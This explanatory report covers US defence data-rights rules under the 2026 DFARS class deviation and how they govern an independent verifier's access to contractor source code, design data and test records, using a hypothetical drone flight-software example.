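# Government data rights and nondisclosure clauses for contractor software under independent review

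## Independent review of contractor software and the rules that govern it

When the US military buys software, the company that wrote it normally keeps ownership and the government receives a licence, which contract lawyers call the government's data rights. The licence determines what officials may do with the code and whether they may show it to outsiders. Independent review depends on permission to share the code outside the government, because the people who check software for the government often work for another private firm. The detailed terms are in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the rulebook for US defence contracts. Frontier AI raises the same problem, because a reviewer who wants to examine a model closely may need its weights, the numbers learned in training, and the developer has strong reasons not to hand them over.

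### The parties to a review

In a hypothetical case, the government orders a surveillance drone from a large aircraft manufacturer, which hires a small company to supply the flight software. This software reads the sensors and moves the control surfaces. The small company wrote most of the code years earlier with its own money, and it sells versions to other aircraft makers. Before the drone flies over people, the officials in charge want someone other than the author to check the software, so they hire a second engineering firm. That firm also does flight-control work. It does not compete with the small company today, but it could bid against the company next year, or one of the company's rivals could buy the firm.

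The small company has good reason to worry. Source code, the human-readable form of a program, shows another programmer exactly how to reproduce what the program does. An engineer who has studied a clever method for filtering noisy sensor readings will still know it after returning the files.

The manufacturer is the prime contractor because it holds the contract with the government. The small company is a subcontractor, whose contract is with the manufacturer. A programme office inside the military manages the drone project, and a contracting officer awards the contract and administers its terms. The second engineering firm is the verifier, meaning a person or firm outside the developer that examines the software on the government's behalf.

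The verifier and the subcontractor may have no contract with each other. The government holds a licence to the subcontractor's code and can pass on to the verifier only what that licence allows. The rules now in force are in the *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* of the Department of War (the name the Department of Defense now uses). Under these rules, subcontractors at every tier should receive the same protection for their data and software as the prime contractor, and the government may not make a prime contractor force its subcontractors to give up rights beyond the standard licence. If showing material to the prime contractor would compromise a subcontractor's business interests, the contracting officer should, once the prime contractor agrees, let the subcontractor argue for restrictions directly with the government.

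### What a verifier needs to see

In independent verification and validation (IV&V), an organisation separate from the developer checks that software is built correctly and does what is needed. Verification checks each product of the work against the one before it, such as the design against the requirements and the code against the design. Validation checks the finished software against the job it has to do. Suppose the requirements tell a drone to return to its launch point whenever it loses radio contact, and the code does that. Verification would find no fault. But if the military launches the drone from a moving ship, validation should find a serious problem, because the ship will have left the launch point.

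A verifier can learn a good deal by running the program, but only about the situations someone thought to test. A program whose behaviour depends on thirty independent yes-or-no conditions has 2³⁰ possible combinations, just over a billion, which would take about 34 years to test at one a second. With the source code, the verifier can see which conditions interact, concentrate the tests there, and run tools that search the code for faults without executing it.

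More basically, having the source code and the scripts and settings that turn it into a working program lets a verifier rebuild the software and compare the result with what the aircraft carries. Without that comparison, nobody can be sure that the reviewed version is the installed one. A verifier who has only the compiled program could in principle work backwards towards something like source code, but under the standard nondisclosure agreement, a recipient may not decompile or reverse engineer software that the government holds under its narrowest licence.

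The verifier needs design documents as well as source code, because the code alone does not show what the software is meant to do. A line that converts altitude from feet to metres looks correct until the verifier learns that the sensor already reports metres. The verifier also needs test records, which show the cases the developer tried, what failed and what changed afterwards. The verifier can then repeat a sample of the tests rather than trust the recorded results.

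### A licence, and something to use it on

Under the Department of War text, the government obtains its rights through an irrevocable licence, and the contractor keeps every right it has not granted. The subcontractor in the drone case can therefore go on selling its flight software to other customers, but it cannot cancel the government's licence after a quarrel with the programme office. The scope of the licence depends mainly on who paid for the development.

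The standard licences cover the rights to use, modify, reproduce, release, perform, display and disclose software. Flying the drone requires only the right to use the software, but sending the code to an outside verifier requires a right to release or disclose it. A licence can allow broad use while strictly limiting release and disclosure.

A licence to source code does not require the contractor to deliver it, because the rules treat delivery separately. Contracting officers must specify in the contract which technical data, software and documentation the contractor has to deliver, when, and how the government will judge whether a delivery is acceptable. As far as practicable, each item gets its own line in the contract and its own price. If the drone contract calls for only a working program and a user manual, the government could hold the broadest possible licence to the source code and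 still have no copy to give the verifier.

The opposite can also happen. The programme office may have the complete source on its own servers, under a licence that stops it from sending the files to the firm it has hired. An IV&V plan has to settle both matters, preferably before the government signs the development contract, because afterwards it may be bargaining with the only possible seller. Under the department's general policy, however, officials are to acquire only the data, software and rights necessary to satisfy agency needs. They can still buy what a review requires, but someone has to foresee the review and record it as a need.

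### How the DFARS sorts the material

The licence also depends on the type of material. Four definitions largely determine that type, and they differ from ordinary usage.

The Department of War's definition of *computer software* covers much more than computer programs, which are recorded sets of instructions that can cause a computer to perform a specific operation. It also includes source code, listings of source and object code, design details, algorithms, processes, flow charts, formulae, and related material that would enable someone to reproduce, recreate or recompile the software. A written description of the drone's control algorithm can therefore count as software even though no computer could run it. Build scripts also fit the definition.

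*Computer software documentation* means owner's manuals, user's manuals, installation and operating instructions, and similar items that explain what the software can do or how to use it. Under these rules, the term excludes design papers, though engineers often call them "documentation". The government gets its broadest licence in any documentation that the contract requires the contractor to deliver, whoever paid for the program. Detailed design papers come under the software's licence, which may be far narrower.

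*Technical data* is recorded information of a scientific or technical nature, in any form. It includes software documentation, but not software itself or financial, administrative, pricing or management information. Most test reports would qualify as technical data.

*Computer database* means a collection of data recorded in a form that a computer can process. The term also excludes software. In the drone case, a file of recorded sensor readings that the subcontractor uses for testing is a database. The readings are presumably also technical data, since they are technical information. A large collection of material that is neither scientific nor technical appears to fit neither of the two main categories, which will matter for the data that developers use to train AI models.

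Some material is hard to classify as either software or technical data. For example, a contractor and a contracting officer could reasonably disagree about a short architectural overview that describes the software without enabling anyone to recreate it. An executable test script is a program, but the printed results of running it are not. Naming each item the verifier will need in the contract avoids much of the argument over what the contractor has to hand over, but the parties may still disagree about which licence applies.

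### The statutes and the 2026 class deviation

Two groups of statutes in title 10 of the United States Code are the basis for these rules. Sections 3771 to 3775 cover rights in technical data, and the equal treatment of subcontractors comes from section 3771. Sections 3781 to 3786 cover how the government questions a contractor's restrictions and how the contractor justifies them. Congress wrote both groups for technical data. The department has largely built a parallel scheme for software by regulation, so it can probably change the software terms more freely than the data terms.

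The Defense Department changed the text of both through a class deviation, number 2026-O0036, which contracting officers have used since 1 February 2026. A class deviation is an official instruction to use replacement text instead of the codified regulation until formal rulemaking is finished. Agencies can issue one without formal rulemaking, as Jackson Lewis' *DoD Seeks Contractors' Input on Major Defense FAR Supplement Overhaul* (2026) explains. This one is part of a wider rewriting of federal procurement rules under an executive order that would keep only provisions "required by statute or essential to sound procurement". It stays in effect until the department rescinds it or incorporates it into the permanent regulations.

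The law firm Wiley, which reviews the new text part by part in *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026), judges that most of the changes are meant to streamline the rules and make their language plainer. The department also regrouped the rules, which previously had one subpart for technical data and another for software. The new DFARS has one subpart for noncommercial products and software, meaning those not sold, licensed or offered to the public, and another for commercial ones. Wiley also identifies some substantive changes, including a longer period in which the government may challenge a contractor's restrictions.

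The merger explains why two familiar clauses have become one. Every number below begins with 252.227-.

| Subject of the clause | Old number | New number |
|---|---|---|
| Rights in noncommercial technical data, software and documentation | 7013 and 7014 | 7989 |
| Technical data for commercial products and services | 7015 | 7990 |
| The bidder's list of restrictions it will assert | 7017 | 7992 |
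| Rights under small-business research programmes | 7018 | 7993 |
| Duties of a contractor that receives another firm's restricted material | 7025 | 7994 |
| Checking and challenging asserted restrictions | 7019 and 7037 | 7997 |

These pairs match the clauses by title and function. The Department of War published marked-up copies of the old text but cautions in its official list, *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations* (2025), that they are not crosswalks to the new text. Earlier rulemaking supports at least the first pair. Companies commenting on a rule in the Federal Register (2024) discussed clause 7013 as covering the parts of a commercial item developed in any part at government expense, and clause 7989 now covers the technical data for those parts.

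Officials can replace a deviation as quickly as they issued it. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40*, which covers information security, superseded a text from December 2025. The data-rights text has been more stable. The official list dates it to 21 January 2026 and shows no later version. *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations*, which Wiley updated into August 2026, records revisions to four other parts of the DFARS but none to this one.

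Permanent rules are on the way for both the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which covers the whole government, and the DFARS, which supplements it for defence. In June 2026 the FAR Council issued the first four of twelve planned proposals to rewrite the FAR, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). A second batch, issued on 18 September with comments due by 19 October, included FAR Part 27 on patents, data and copyrights, as Wiley reported in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. It did not replace the defence text, because defence contracting officers use the DFARS subparts on data rights instead of the corresponding FAR subpart. The DFARS will have its own round of public comment. The Pentagon began gathering suggestions from contractors in February 2026, before any formal proposal.

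The old clause numbers will remain in use for years because, as Jackson Lewis points out, the new text affects only future contracts unless the parties modify an existing one. A verifier hired today to check flight software from a 2021 contract would find clause 7014 in the developer's contract and clause 7994 in its own.

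## How funding decides what licence the government holds

Under the Department of War text, the government gets unlimited rights in software developed entirely with its money, and government purpose rights if the contractor shared the cost. If the contractor paid for all the development, the government gets restricted rights in software and limited rights in technical data. Clause 252.227-7989, which replaced clauses 7013 and 7014, contains these four standard licences. The parties can also negotiate a special licence.

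The government's rights in technical data usually depend on who paid to develop the thing the data describe. If the subcontractor designed a sensor at its own expense and the government later paid for detailed manufacturing drawings of it, the government would get only limited rights in the drawings. Nash and Felder explain in *Demystifying IP/Data Rights in Government Contracts* (2024) that who paid for the data themselves matters only when the data do not relate to any item, component or process. For software, the government's rights depend on who paid to develop the software.

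### When software counts as developed

A computer program counts as developed once someone has run it successfully and tested it enough to show people skilled in the field that it can reasonably be expected to do its job. Algorithms, design details and other software that is not a program need testing or analysis to the same standard. Hardware must exist and be workable but need not be ready for sale.

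If the subcontractor had a working, tested navigation program before it signed the drone contract, it developed that program at private expense. If it brought a half-finished program and completed it with contract money, the funding is mixed. The answer is less clear when the government pays to adapt a program that already works. Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up the Government-Industry Advisory Panel on Technical Data Rights, which included officials and company representatives, to review these rules. In its *2018 Report*, the panel could not agree on where adaptation ends and development begins, and some members wrote a minority position.

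### What counts as private money

Development is exclusively at private expense if the contractor charged its entire cost to indirect cost pools, to something other than a government contract, or to both. An indirect cost pool collects expenses that a company does not charge to any single contract, such as general research and the cost of preparing bids. The company spreads the pool across its contracts as a percentage added to their price, so the government pays a share of it.

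Software can therefore count as private even when the government has reimbursed much of its cost. Suppose the subcontractor spends $2 million from its research pool on a navigation program, and government contracts reimburse 90% of the pool. The government could pay $1.8 million, and the program would still count as privately developed. But if the subcontractor charged even $50,000 of the development directly to the drone contract, the funding would be mixed, because the definition sets no minimum for direct charges.

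The technical data statute, *Proprietary Contractor Data and Rights in Technical Data* in the U.S. Code, leaves the definition of private expense to the Secretary of Defense but forbids counting independent research and bid costs as federal funds. The Defense Department applies the same definition to software.

A contractor's overspending on a fixed-price contract does not count as private funding. If the subcontractor agrees to write a module for $1 million and spends $1.3 million, the extra $300,000 does not turn government funding into mixed funding. Nash and Felder raise two less clear cases: how to treat government money that arrives through a grant or cooperative agreement, and whether a contractor may choose to do some work from its research pool so that it can call the work privately funded.

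Officials should apply the funding test to the smallest portion of the software that they can practicably separate, such as a subroutine that performs one function. The government can therefore hold different licences to different parts of one program. This protects a company that adds its own older code to a government project, but it creates a great deal of paperwork. According to the Government-Industry Advisory Panel, contractors worried about mixed funding often have engineers label technical data and source files portion by portion.

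### Who outside the government may see the material

With unlimited rights, the government may give the material to anyone for any purpose. It could give the code to one of the subcontractor's competitors, and that competitor could then sell products based on it. The licence does not require a verifier to sign anything before receiving a copy.

Government purpose rights allow unrestricted use inside the government. Recipients outside it may use the material only for activities in which the US government is a party. These include competitive procurement, so a rival firm could use the code to prepare a bid for government work, but not to improve a product for private customers. Checking software for a military programme office is also a government purpose and does not require the owner's consent. Before receiving the material, however, the recipient must either be subject to the standard nondisclosure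 agreement (NDA) or hold a government contract containing clause 252.227-7994 (formerly 7025), which imposes similar duties.

Government purpose rights normally last five years, though the parties can negotiate a different period. When the period ends, the government has unlimited rights. The period starts when the parties sign the contract, modification or similar agreement that required the development, so most of the five years can pass before the contractor on a long project delivers any code.

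Limited rights, which cover technical data only, allow use inside the government but not for manufacture. Without the owner's written permission, officials may release the data outside the government in only three situations:

- for emergency repair and overhaul;
- to a covered government support contractor, an independent firm hired mainly to advise on managing or overseeing a programme;
- to a foreign government that needs the data for evaluation or information, as long as the release is in the United States' interest and excludes detailed manufacturing or process data.

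The recipient must sign the NDA or work under clause 7994. Officials must also notify the owner before the release, or as soon as practicable in an emergency. The U.S. Code contains another exception, for interface data needed to separate one item from a system or fit a replacement into it. In 2024 Nash and Felder expected this exception to be added to the regulations soon, but the 2026 definition of limited rights still omits it.

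### Restricted rights, item by item

Restricted rights apply only to noncommercial software. For commercial software, the government normally accepts the licence that the seller offers the public. The definition of restricted rights has five items:

1. The government may use a program on one computer at a time. It may not time-share the program or let more than one terminal or processor access it, unless the contract permits this.
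2. An agency may transfer the program to another agency without the contractor's permission, as long as it notifies the contractor and destroys all its own copies of the program and the related documentation.
3. The government may make a reasonable number of copies for safekeeping, backup, modification and the other activities that the definition permits.
4. The government may modify the software, but the modified version remains under the same limits on use and release.
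5. The government may release the software to contractors, and let them use and modify it, for certain purposes. Service contractors may diagnose and correct deficiencies, combine the program with others, or respond to urgent tactical situations. Contractors may also make emergency repairs. The last purpose is the management and oversight of a programme by a person authorised to receive restricted-rights software, including under a covered government support contract.

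A contractor that receives software under item 5 must either be subject to the NDA or work under clause 7994, and may not reverse engineer the software. The limits in items 1 to 4 still apply, so a verifier that wants to run a thousand simulated flights in parallel would need a contract term allowing more than one computer. The previous DFARS clause, *Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* (2025), split the same contractor purposes into three items, which gave it seven items in total.

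Oversight is the most natural basis for IV&V. The word "including" suggests that firms other than covered support contractors can qualify, but the definition leaves unclear who else is "authorised". A verifier might instead rely on the purpose of diagnosing and correcting deficiencies, which fits a firm hired to find and fix faults better than one hired only to report them. Under it, the government would also have to tell the owner which contractor had received the code.

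Limited rights have no equivalent exception for diagnosing faults. A service contractor could receive the subcontractor's private source code to diagnose a fault but would still need the subcontractor's permission to see the private design data for the sensor that feeds the code.

### Material with unlimited rights whoever paid

The government gets unlimited rights in some material even if the contractor developed the underlying product with its own money. Much of this material is useful to a verifier.

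Form, fit and function data describe an item's overall physical characteristics, functions and performance in enough detail to identify an interchangeable replacement. For a navigation unit, they might include its dimensions, connectors, output format and required accuracy. The verifier can check the unit's behaviour against this description without seeing how it works inside.

The government also gets unlimited rights in technical data needed for installation, operation, maintenance or training, except detailed manufacturing or process data. Under the clause, this category covers only technical data, but companies complained to the Government-Industry Advisory Panel that some solicitations had stretched it to include computer programs.

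The same reasoning applies to required software documentation, such as user manuals. In its rule *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2024), the Department of Defense explained that the statute does not let contractors restrict these manuals because people need them to install, operate and maintain software.

Studies, analyses and test data belong on the list if the contractor produced them under a contract that specified the work. This rule is valuable for IV&V. If the drone contract requires the subcontractor to test its private navigation program in a simulator, the government can give the results to anyone, although the source code remains under restricted rights. Results from tests that the company ran years earlier for its own purposes would not qualify on this ground.

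The remaining categories mostly preserve access that the government or the public already has:

- corrections and changes to material that the government supplied;
- publicly available material, and material that the contractor previously released without restrictions, except through the sale of the material or the business;
- material in which the government obtained unlimited rights through another contract or a negotiation;
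- material whose restrictions have expired.

When the department merged the old clauses, it left some broken cross-references. The guidance on privately funded software refers to exceptions 12 to 15 in a list that ends at 11, and the list in the contract clause jumps from item 11 to item 17. The intended categories are fairly easy to work out from the older text, but the parties could still argue over the errors.

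The U.S. Code also departs from the funding test for certain modular system interfaces, the connections that let one component be swapped for another. The government gets government purpose rights in the technical data for these interfaces even if the contractor paid for all the development, but in that case it must negotiate reasonable compensation. The solicitation and contract must identify the interface.

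Some information that a reviewer wants may fall outside the scheme. In *Raytheon Co. v. United States*, the Court of Federal Claims held that vendor lists were not technical data because nobody could use them to design, manufacture, operate or reproduce a part. Nash and Felder point out that the court looked at the nature of the information. The court was not persuaded by the argument that technical experts used the lists for technical work. A programme office that wants the verifier to see such a list should negotiate a separate term for it.

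### Specially negotiated licences

The parties can change the standard licence by agreement. A programme office with restricted rights might pay for permission to run the software on fifty test machines, or to send it to a named IV&V firm for any kind of review. The subcontractor does not have to sell these additional rights, but it must promptly start negotiating if the government asks for them. Any agreement becomes part of the contract and must state what the government may release to others.

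The government can also accept fewer rights than it would normally receive, in return for a lower price or something else it wants, but it may not accept less than limited rights in technical data or restricted rights in software. Restricted rights include release for programme oversight, so a contractor cannot negotiate that exception away.

Officials are generally supposed to seek additional rights only when they need to disclose the material outside the government, or when competition would probably save more than the rights cost. An IV&V plan can meet the disclosure condition. But the government's bargaining position is strongest before the development contract is in place, when a programme office often does not know what it will need. The Government-Industry Advisory Panel considered this the main weakness of negotiated licences. It suggested limiting the additional rights to one programme,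 use or period, which would reduce the price and the damage to the owner's other business.

Congress has pushed the Department of Defense towards negotiation. The Department of Defense (2019) described a statutory preference for special licences when it acquires customised technical data to support major weapon systems. Under the U.S. Code, the parties must negotiate their rights in technical data on items with mixed funding unless the Secretary of Defense finds negotiation impracticable. The 2026 regulation nevertheless keeps government purpose rights as the standard result.

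### A worked example

Suppose the drone's flight-control program has three parts. The navigation module estimates the aircraft's position, and the subcontractor finished it with its own money before the drone project began. The control module moves the control surfaces. The company started it with money from its research pool and completed it with money charged directly to the drone project. The test harness feeds simulated sensor readings to the other modules and records their responses, and the government paid for all of it.

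On 1 March 2026, the prime contractor and the subcontractor sign the subcontract that requires the new work. It also requires the source code of all three parts, which the subcontractor delivers on 1 March 2029.

| Part | Licence | What the verifier may receive |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation module | Restricted rights | Source code for a permitted purpose, such as oversight, under the NDA or clause 7994 |
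| Control module, before 1 March 2031 | Government purpose rights | Source code for any government purpose, under the NDA or clause 7994 |
| Control module, from 1 March 2031 | Unlimited rights | Source code for any purpose, with no NDA required |
| Test harness | Unlimited rights | Source code for any purpose, with no NDA required |

The company has only two years of exclusive commercial use of the control module after delivering it, because the five-year period began when it signed the subcontract. From March 2031, the government could give the module to a rival for use in civilian drones. If the parties sign a modification in 2030 that requires a new landing function, the five years for that function start then, and the verifier might receive one module with two expiry dates.

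The restrictions on the navigation module have no automatic end date. The verifier needs this module to rebuild and run the complete program, so the one-computer limit still affects tests of the whole program after the control module becomes unrestricted. The purpose of the review also matters. If the programme office wanted an outside firm to study flight-control code for a general research project, government purpose rights would cover the control module, but the office probably could not justify releasing the navigation module as oversight of the drone programme.

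The government's rights may also vary more within the control module than the table shows. If the company can show that it wrote a separable routine for filtering sensor readings entirely at its own expense, it can assert restricted rights in that routine alone. The verifier would then have broad access to the rest of the module but narrower access to the routine that selects which sensor readings the module uses.

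### Data from small-business research

The Small Business Innovation Research and Small Business Technology Transfer programmes are a large exception to the funding test. The government pays small companies for research under these programmes, but for 20 years it receives only limited rights in the resulting technical data and restricted rights in the software. It still receives unlimited rights in the categories that carry them regardless of who paid, such as required software documentation.

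The 20 years begin when the government awards the contract under which the company creates the material. When they end, the government gets government purpose rights, which never become unlimited rights. The Department of Defense introduced this arrangement in a rule that took effect in January 2025, replacing an extendable five-year period followed by unlimited rights. The current clause is 252.227-7993, formerly 252.227-7018.

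The protection also covers later work that extends or completes the original research, even when the money comes from elsewhere. If the subcontractor had first written the control module under one of these programmes, the verifier could face restricted rights in the new code even if the drone project paid for all of it. The government may negotiate a different licence only after awarding the contract, and only if the company agrees.

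### The dispute over the funding test

The usual defence of the test is that whoever pays for development should benefit from it. The Government-Industry Advisory Panel noted that officials and established defence contractors understand this principle. Companies gain even from work that the government pays for in full, because they keep ownership, can patent inventions and have engineers who know the technology. But when applying the test, the two sides rarely agree on what counts as development, which money is private or how finely to divide a program. Companies also have to keep records they would not otherwise need.

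The panel disagreed most sharply over indirect costs. Government members argued that contractors take little or no risk with research that the government reimburses, sometimes about 30 days after receiving the bill. One official proposed that the government receive government purpose rights in technical data from such research. Industry members replied that research can fail, that the Pentagon or Congress can cancel the programme it was meant for, and that higher overhead makes a company's next bid less competitive. They also asked why a company would invest if the government could give the results to its competitors.

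Reimbursement through overhead reduces a contractor's risk, but a company that loses business has fewer contracts over which to spread the cost. The panel had no data on how much research companies would abandon if the rule changed, and it recommended an independent study. One option for the study to consider was treating indirect costs as private money for a limited time and as government money afterwards.

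The panel also considered replacing the funding test. The government could buy rights according to its needs, but it often cannot predict those needs. Its rights could instead widen automatically after a set time or a specified event, which would require less accounting if the parties could agree on the trigger. The owner could also license other suppliers directly in return for a royalty. The panel recommended keeping the funding test until government and industry could agree on something better.

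Who paid for a module has little to do with how much harm a fault in it could cause. This is a weakness of the funding test for independent review, and the argument over rewards does not address it. The verifier has freer access to the government-funded test harness, where an error might only spoil a test, than to the privately funded navigation module, where an error could crash the drone.

In 2026 Congress considered changing the default as part of a campaign to let the military repair its own equipment. The House Armed Services Committee adopted an amendment from the Democrat Maggie Goodlander and the Republican Pat Harrigan that would give the Pentagon government purpose rights by default, as Breaking Defense reported in *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language* (2026). A contractor would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it was entitled to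 narrower terms, according to *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY2027 NDAA with Military Right-To-Repair Provisions*, from the Intellectual Property Owners Association (IPO). The House committee's chairman, Mike Rogers, objected that the government would gain overly broad rights in privately developed technology.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill also makes government purpose rights the default, Defense Daily reported. The committee's *FY2027 NDAA Executive Summary* describes the change as shifting the burden of proof to contractors. Defence companies warn that the bills could weaken their intellectual property, but some scholars think the provisions would still protect patents and trade secrets, as Robertson reported in *Defense right to repair spurs debate over contractors' IP rights* (2026).

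Industry groups asked Congress to establish the need for a new law before passing one. In their joint letter, IPO's *Multi Association Letter on FY27 NDAA IP Provisions* (2026), they pointed out that the previous year's defence act already requires the department to identify missing technical data and negotiate for them. According to a House committee spokesperson quoted in Fox News's *Trump-backed military right-to-repair plan stripped from Congress' final defense bill*, Congress had dropped a right-to-repair provision from that act and ordered an audit of whether the gaps came from defective laws or contracts.

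The House version would keep the funding test, so a company could still retain restricted rights by proving that it paid for the software. But a company that had lost the accounting records for a ten-year-old module might have to accept government purpose rights, and a verifier could then receive the module for any government purpose. Both chambers' provisions were still proposals when the industry groups wrote in September 2026.

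## Ordering the source code, and the exception for commercial software

Even if Congress makes government purpose rights the default, a contractor will have to deliver source code only if the contract orders it. The Department of Defense's *Acquisition and Management of Contractor-Prepared Data* (2025), the manual officials use to order technical data and software, describes licence rights as "of little value" until the contractor delivers the material they cover. According to Burr & Forman's *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data*, many contracting officers wrongly believed that the standard data-rights clauses themselves required delivery, and they did not consistently list what they wanted.

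### Writing the order

Officials order data and software through a contract data requirements list. Each entry describes one deliverable, including its content, its format, when and where the contractor must deliver it, and how the government will inspect it. The government issues the list with the solicitation, so bidders can price each item while still competing.

If an entry reads only "source code", the verifier could receive files that nobody outside the company can turn into a working program. The Department of War therefore advises officials to also consider build procedures, scripts, tools, libraries, test results and data sets. Delivered software should not depend on other software unless the contractor includes it or the government can buy it commercially, with adequate rights in either case. If the drone's control module calls a mathematics library that the subcontractor wrote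 for another customer, the order has to cover that library too.

The contract must also state what makes a delivery acceptable. For IV&V, a sensible test would be whether a government engineer can use the delivered files to build, on a clean computer, the same program that the aircraft carries. If a delivery fails the contract's test, officials must require the contractor to correct or replace it, or else negotiate a lower price.

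The government has a stronger remedy for technical data. Under clause 252.227-7996 (formerly 7030), if the data arrive late or deficient, it may withhold 10 percent of the total contract price until it accepts them. The parties can agree on a smaller amount, and the government cannot withhold anything if the contractor was not at fault and could not control the cause. On a $40 million contract, the government could withhold $4 million over a missing maintenance manual, which is probably far more than the manual costs.

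The clause does not cover software, so missing source code, algorithms or design details cannot trigger the withholding, although a missing user manual can. The government can still reject an incomplete software delivery and refuse to pay for that item. But if the source code is priced at $200,000 in a $40 million contract, the company might rather lose that amount than let an outside firm read its code. A programme office that is relying on getting the source code should negotiate a separate withholding term for it.

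### Ordering after the contract is signed

A programme office that did not foresee a review may still be able to order the code through deferred ordering, under clause 252.227-7995 (formerly 7027). Contracting officers include this clause when they see a potential need for material but have no firm requirement before award. The government can then order the material at any time during the contract, or within three years after either its acceptance of everything else the contract requires or the contract's termination, whichever is later. It pays the contractor for converting the material into the required form, copying it and delivering it.

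The clause covers only material first created while performing the contract. Suppose the drone contract ordered only a working program and a user manual, and the government accepts the last aircraft on 30 June 2030. Until 30 June 2033, the government could order the source code of the test harness and of whatever the subcontractor wrote for the control module during the project. It could not order the navigation module, which the company finished before the project began. Ordering code late does not change the licence, so code that qualifies for restricted rights still comes with them.

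The time limit can be shorter for technical data about a subcontractor's part. The prime contractor's obligation to deliver that data ends three years after it accepts the subcontractor's last delivery of the part. If the prime contractor accepted the last sensor in March 2029, the government would have to order the sensor's design data by March 2032, over a year before the general deadline.

The older rules also provided for deferred delivery, in which the contract named the technical data but postponed the handover. The Department of War left that clause's number, 7026, empty in the 2026 text. The manual, published two months before that text, still contains an instruction for officials to use the clause.

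### What negotiators must consider

Congress addressed the planning problem in 2017 with the U.S. Code's *Requirement for consideration of certain matters during acquisition of noncommercial computer software*, now section 4576 of title 10. Whenever the department negotiates for noncommercial software, the Secretary of Defense must ensure that the negotiations consider acquiring everything necessary to:

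- rebuild the software from its original source code and required libraries;
- carry out the required testing;
- install the working program on the relevant hardware.

This is close to what a verifier would ask for, but the law only requires officials to consider these materials, as far as practicable and at the appropriate time in the software's life. An official who considers buying the source code and decides that it costs too much has complied.

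The Department of Defense implemented the section in 2023. It told officials to assess the government's "life-cycle needs" instead of its "minimum needs"; contracting officers had reportedly misunderstood the older phrase. Companies warned that officials might now treat every imaginable future use as a need and overpay. The department answered that officials would also have to weigh other factors, such as the developer's economic interests and the government's costs. In 2026 it moved the detailed instructions from the regulation to companion guidance.

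### The new manual and the alternatives to delivery

The Department of Defense issued its current manual, DoD Manual 5010.12, in November 2025 to replace one from 1993. The old manual's title mentioned only technical data, but the new manual gives detailed instructions for software too. Its principles also apply to agreements outside the normal procurement regulations. Officials should review their data needs before every programme milestone and decide, for each item, whether they need delivery or only access.

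The Department of Defense prefers priced options for needs that are uncertain when the contract is signed. The contractor commits to a price for the source code while it still has competitors, and the government decides later whether to buy. The second choice is escrow, in which a third party holds the code until an agreed event occurs. The event is typically the passage of ten years or the owner going out of business, but the parties can choose any other, such as a crash or a decision to commission an independent review. Escrow usually carries an annual fee. Deferred ordering is the third choice because it is limited in time and scope.

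Under an access arrangement, the files stay with the contractor, and officials read them remotely or at the contractor's premises. A company that fears losing control of its code may accept this more readily than delivery. But the contractor controls the access, which lasts only as long as the contract provides. The usual procedures for listing restrictions, marking files and inspecting them apply only when the contract formally requires delivery. The department warns that officials may therefore mishandle unmarked material.

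"Constructive delivery" is a compromise. The contractor places the files in a government-controlled area of its own repository, where officials inspect and accept them. The contractor cannot then add, remove or change anything, which matters because a verifier needs to know that the code has not changed during the review. The contract must also establish how authorised third parties get access, so a programme office could arrange the verifier's access from the start.

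### How often agencies fail to buy what they need

In *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined five weapon programmes: the F/A-18 and F-35 fighters, the Littoral Combat Ship, the Stryker armoured vehicle and the Virginia-class submarine. All five relied on single suppliers for some maintenance because they lacked technical data or the rights to use them. Four had written strategies for acquiring intellectual property, but none of these contained everything that department policy required. The F-35 programme released its strategy in July 2025, 11 years after GAO recommended that it write one.

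The Army repeatedly tried and failed to get unlimited rights in the data for the basic Stryker vehicle. In 2024, it then gave the prime contractor a technical support contract without competition, at a cost of about $534 million over five years. Nobody knows how much competition would have saved. The Army did better when it added a new medium-calibre weapon to the vehicle. It gave bidders credit for offering broader data rights, and obtained a complete set of technical data for the weapon and its integration.

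GAO chose programmes with known data problems, so its five cases cannot show how common the failures are. In a broader Defense Department survey of more than 200 programmes, half the respondents reported gaps in data or rights that obstructed competition or the military's own maintenance work. Most could not overcome the barriers, and nearly half did not consider the proposed prices fair and reasonable. These are the buyers' accounts, and a contractor might answer that the buyers undervalued its work.

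Most of this evidence concerns repairs. GAO did not examine whether programmes had bought source code for independent reviewers, but a programme office that failed to order the data for foreseeable repairs may well have failed to order the source code for a review too.

Ordering the material does not guarantee that it arrives in usable form. The Stryker weapon project alone produced at least 1,274 separate data deliverables, and programme officials were unsure whether anyone had reviewed everything they received. F/A-18 staff check 5 percent of the items in each delivery and return the whole delivery if they find an error. They reject 80 percent of deliveries because of improper markings. On the F-35, an official told GAO that formally delivered data are often out of date, and the programme pays for access to the contractor's systems to see current versions. A verifier working from an old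 delivery could therefore review software that the aircraft no longer uses.

Programmes also lose track of what they already own. A search of old contracts with an Air Force tool showed that the government had full rights to a problematic F-15 part. By February 2025, individual programmes could no longer use the tool, after funding proved hard to find. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Data License Rights in Air Force Weapon System Contracts* (2025) found that the Air Force generally included data rights in its contracts, but that its practices and records were inconsistent. The auditors concluded that the Air Force lacked reasonable assurance that it had obtained the rights it intended, as MeriTalk's *Watchdog Flags Gaps in Air Force's Data License Use* reported.

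The department accepted all three of GAO's recommendations, which concern advice for older programmes, tools for reviewing deliveries and the sharing of lessons. In September 2026, GAO still listed all three as open. The department expects to publish the new advice in July 2027.

NASA's software engineering requirements call for electronic access to source code, and its IV&V programme depends on that access. A defence programme office, by contrast, has to identify the need itself for each contract and find the money.

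### Commercial software

All of these ordering tools work best for noncommercial software. For commercial software, the Department of War tells officials to accept the licence that the vendor customarily offers the public, unless it conflicts with federal procurement law or fails to meet users' needs. No DFARS clause sets the government's rights in commercial software. Officials may not require a vendor to grant extra rights or to supply technical information that it does not customarily give the public, except information documenting changes that the government paid for. If a vendor adapted a commercial mapping program for the drone at government expense, the programme office could demand a record of the adaptation but not the source code of the original program.

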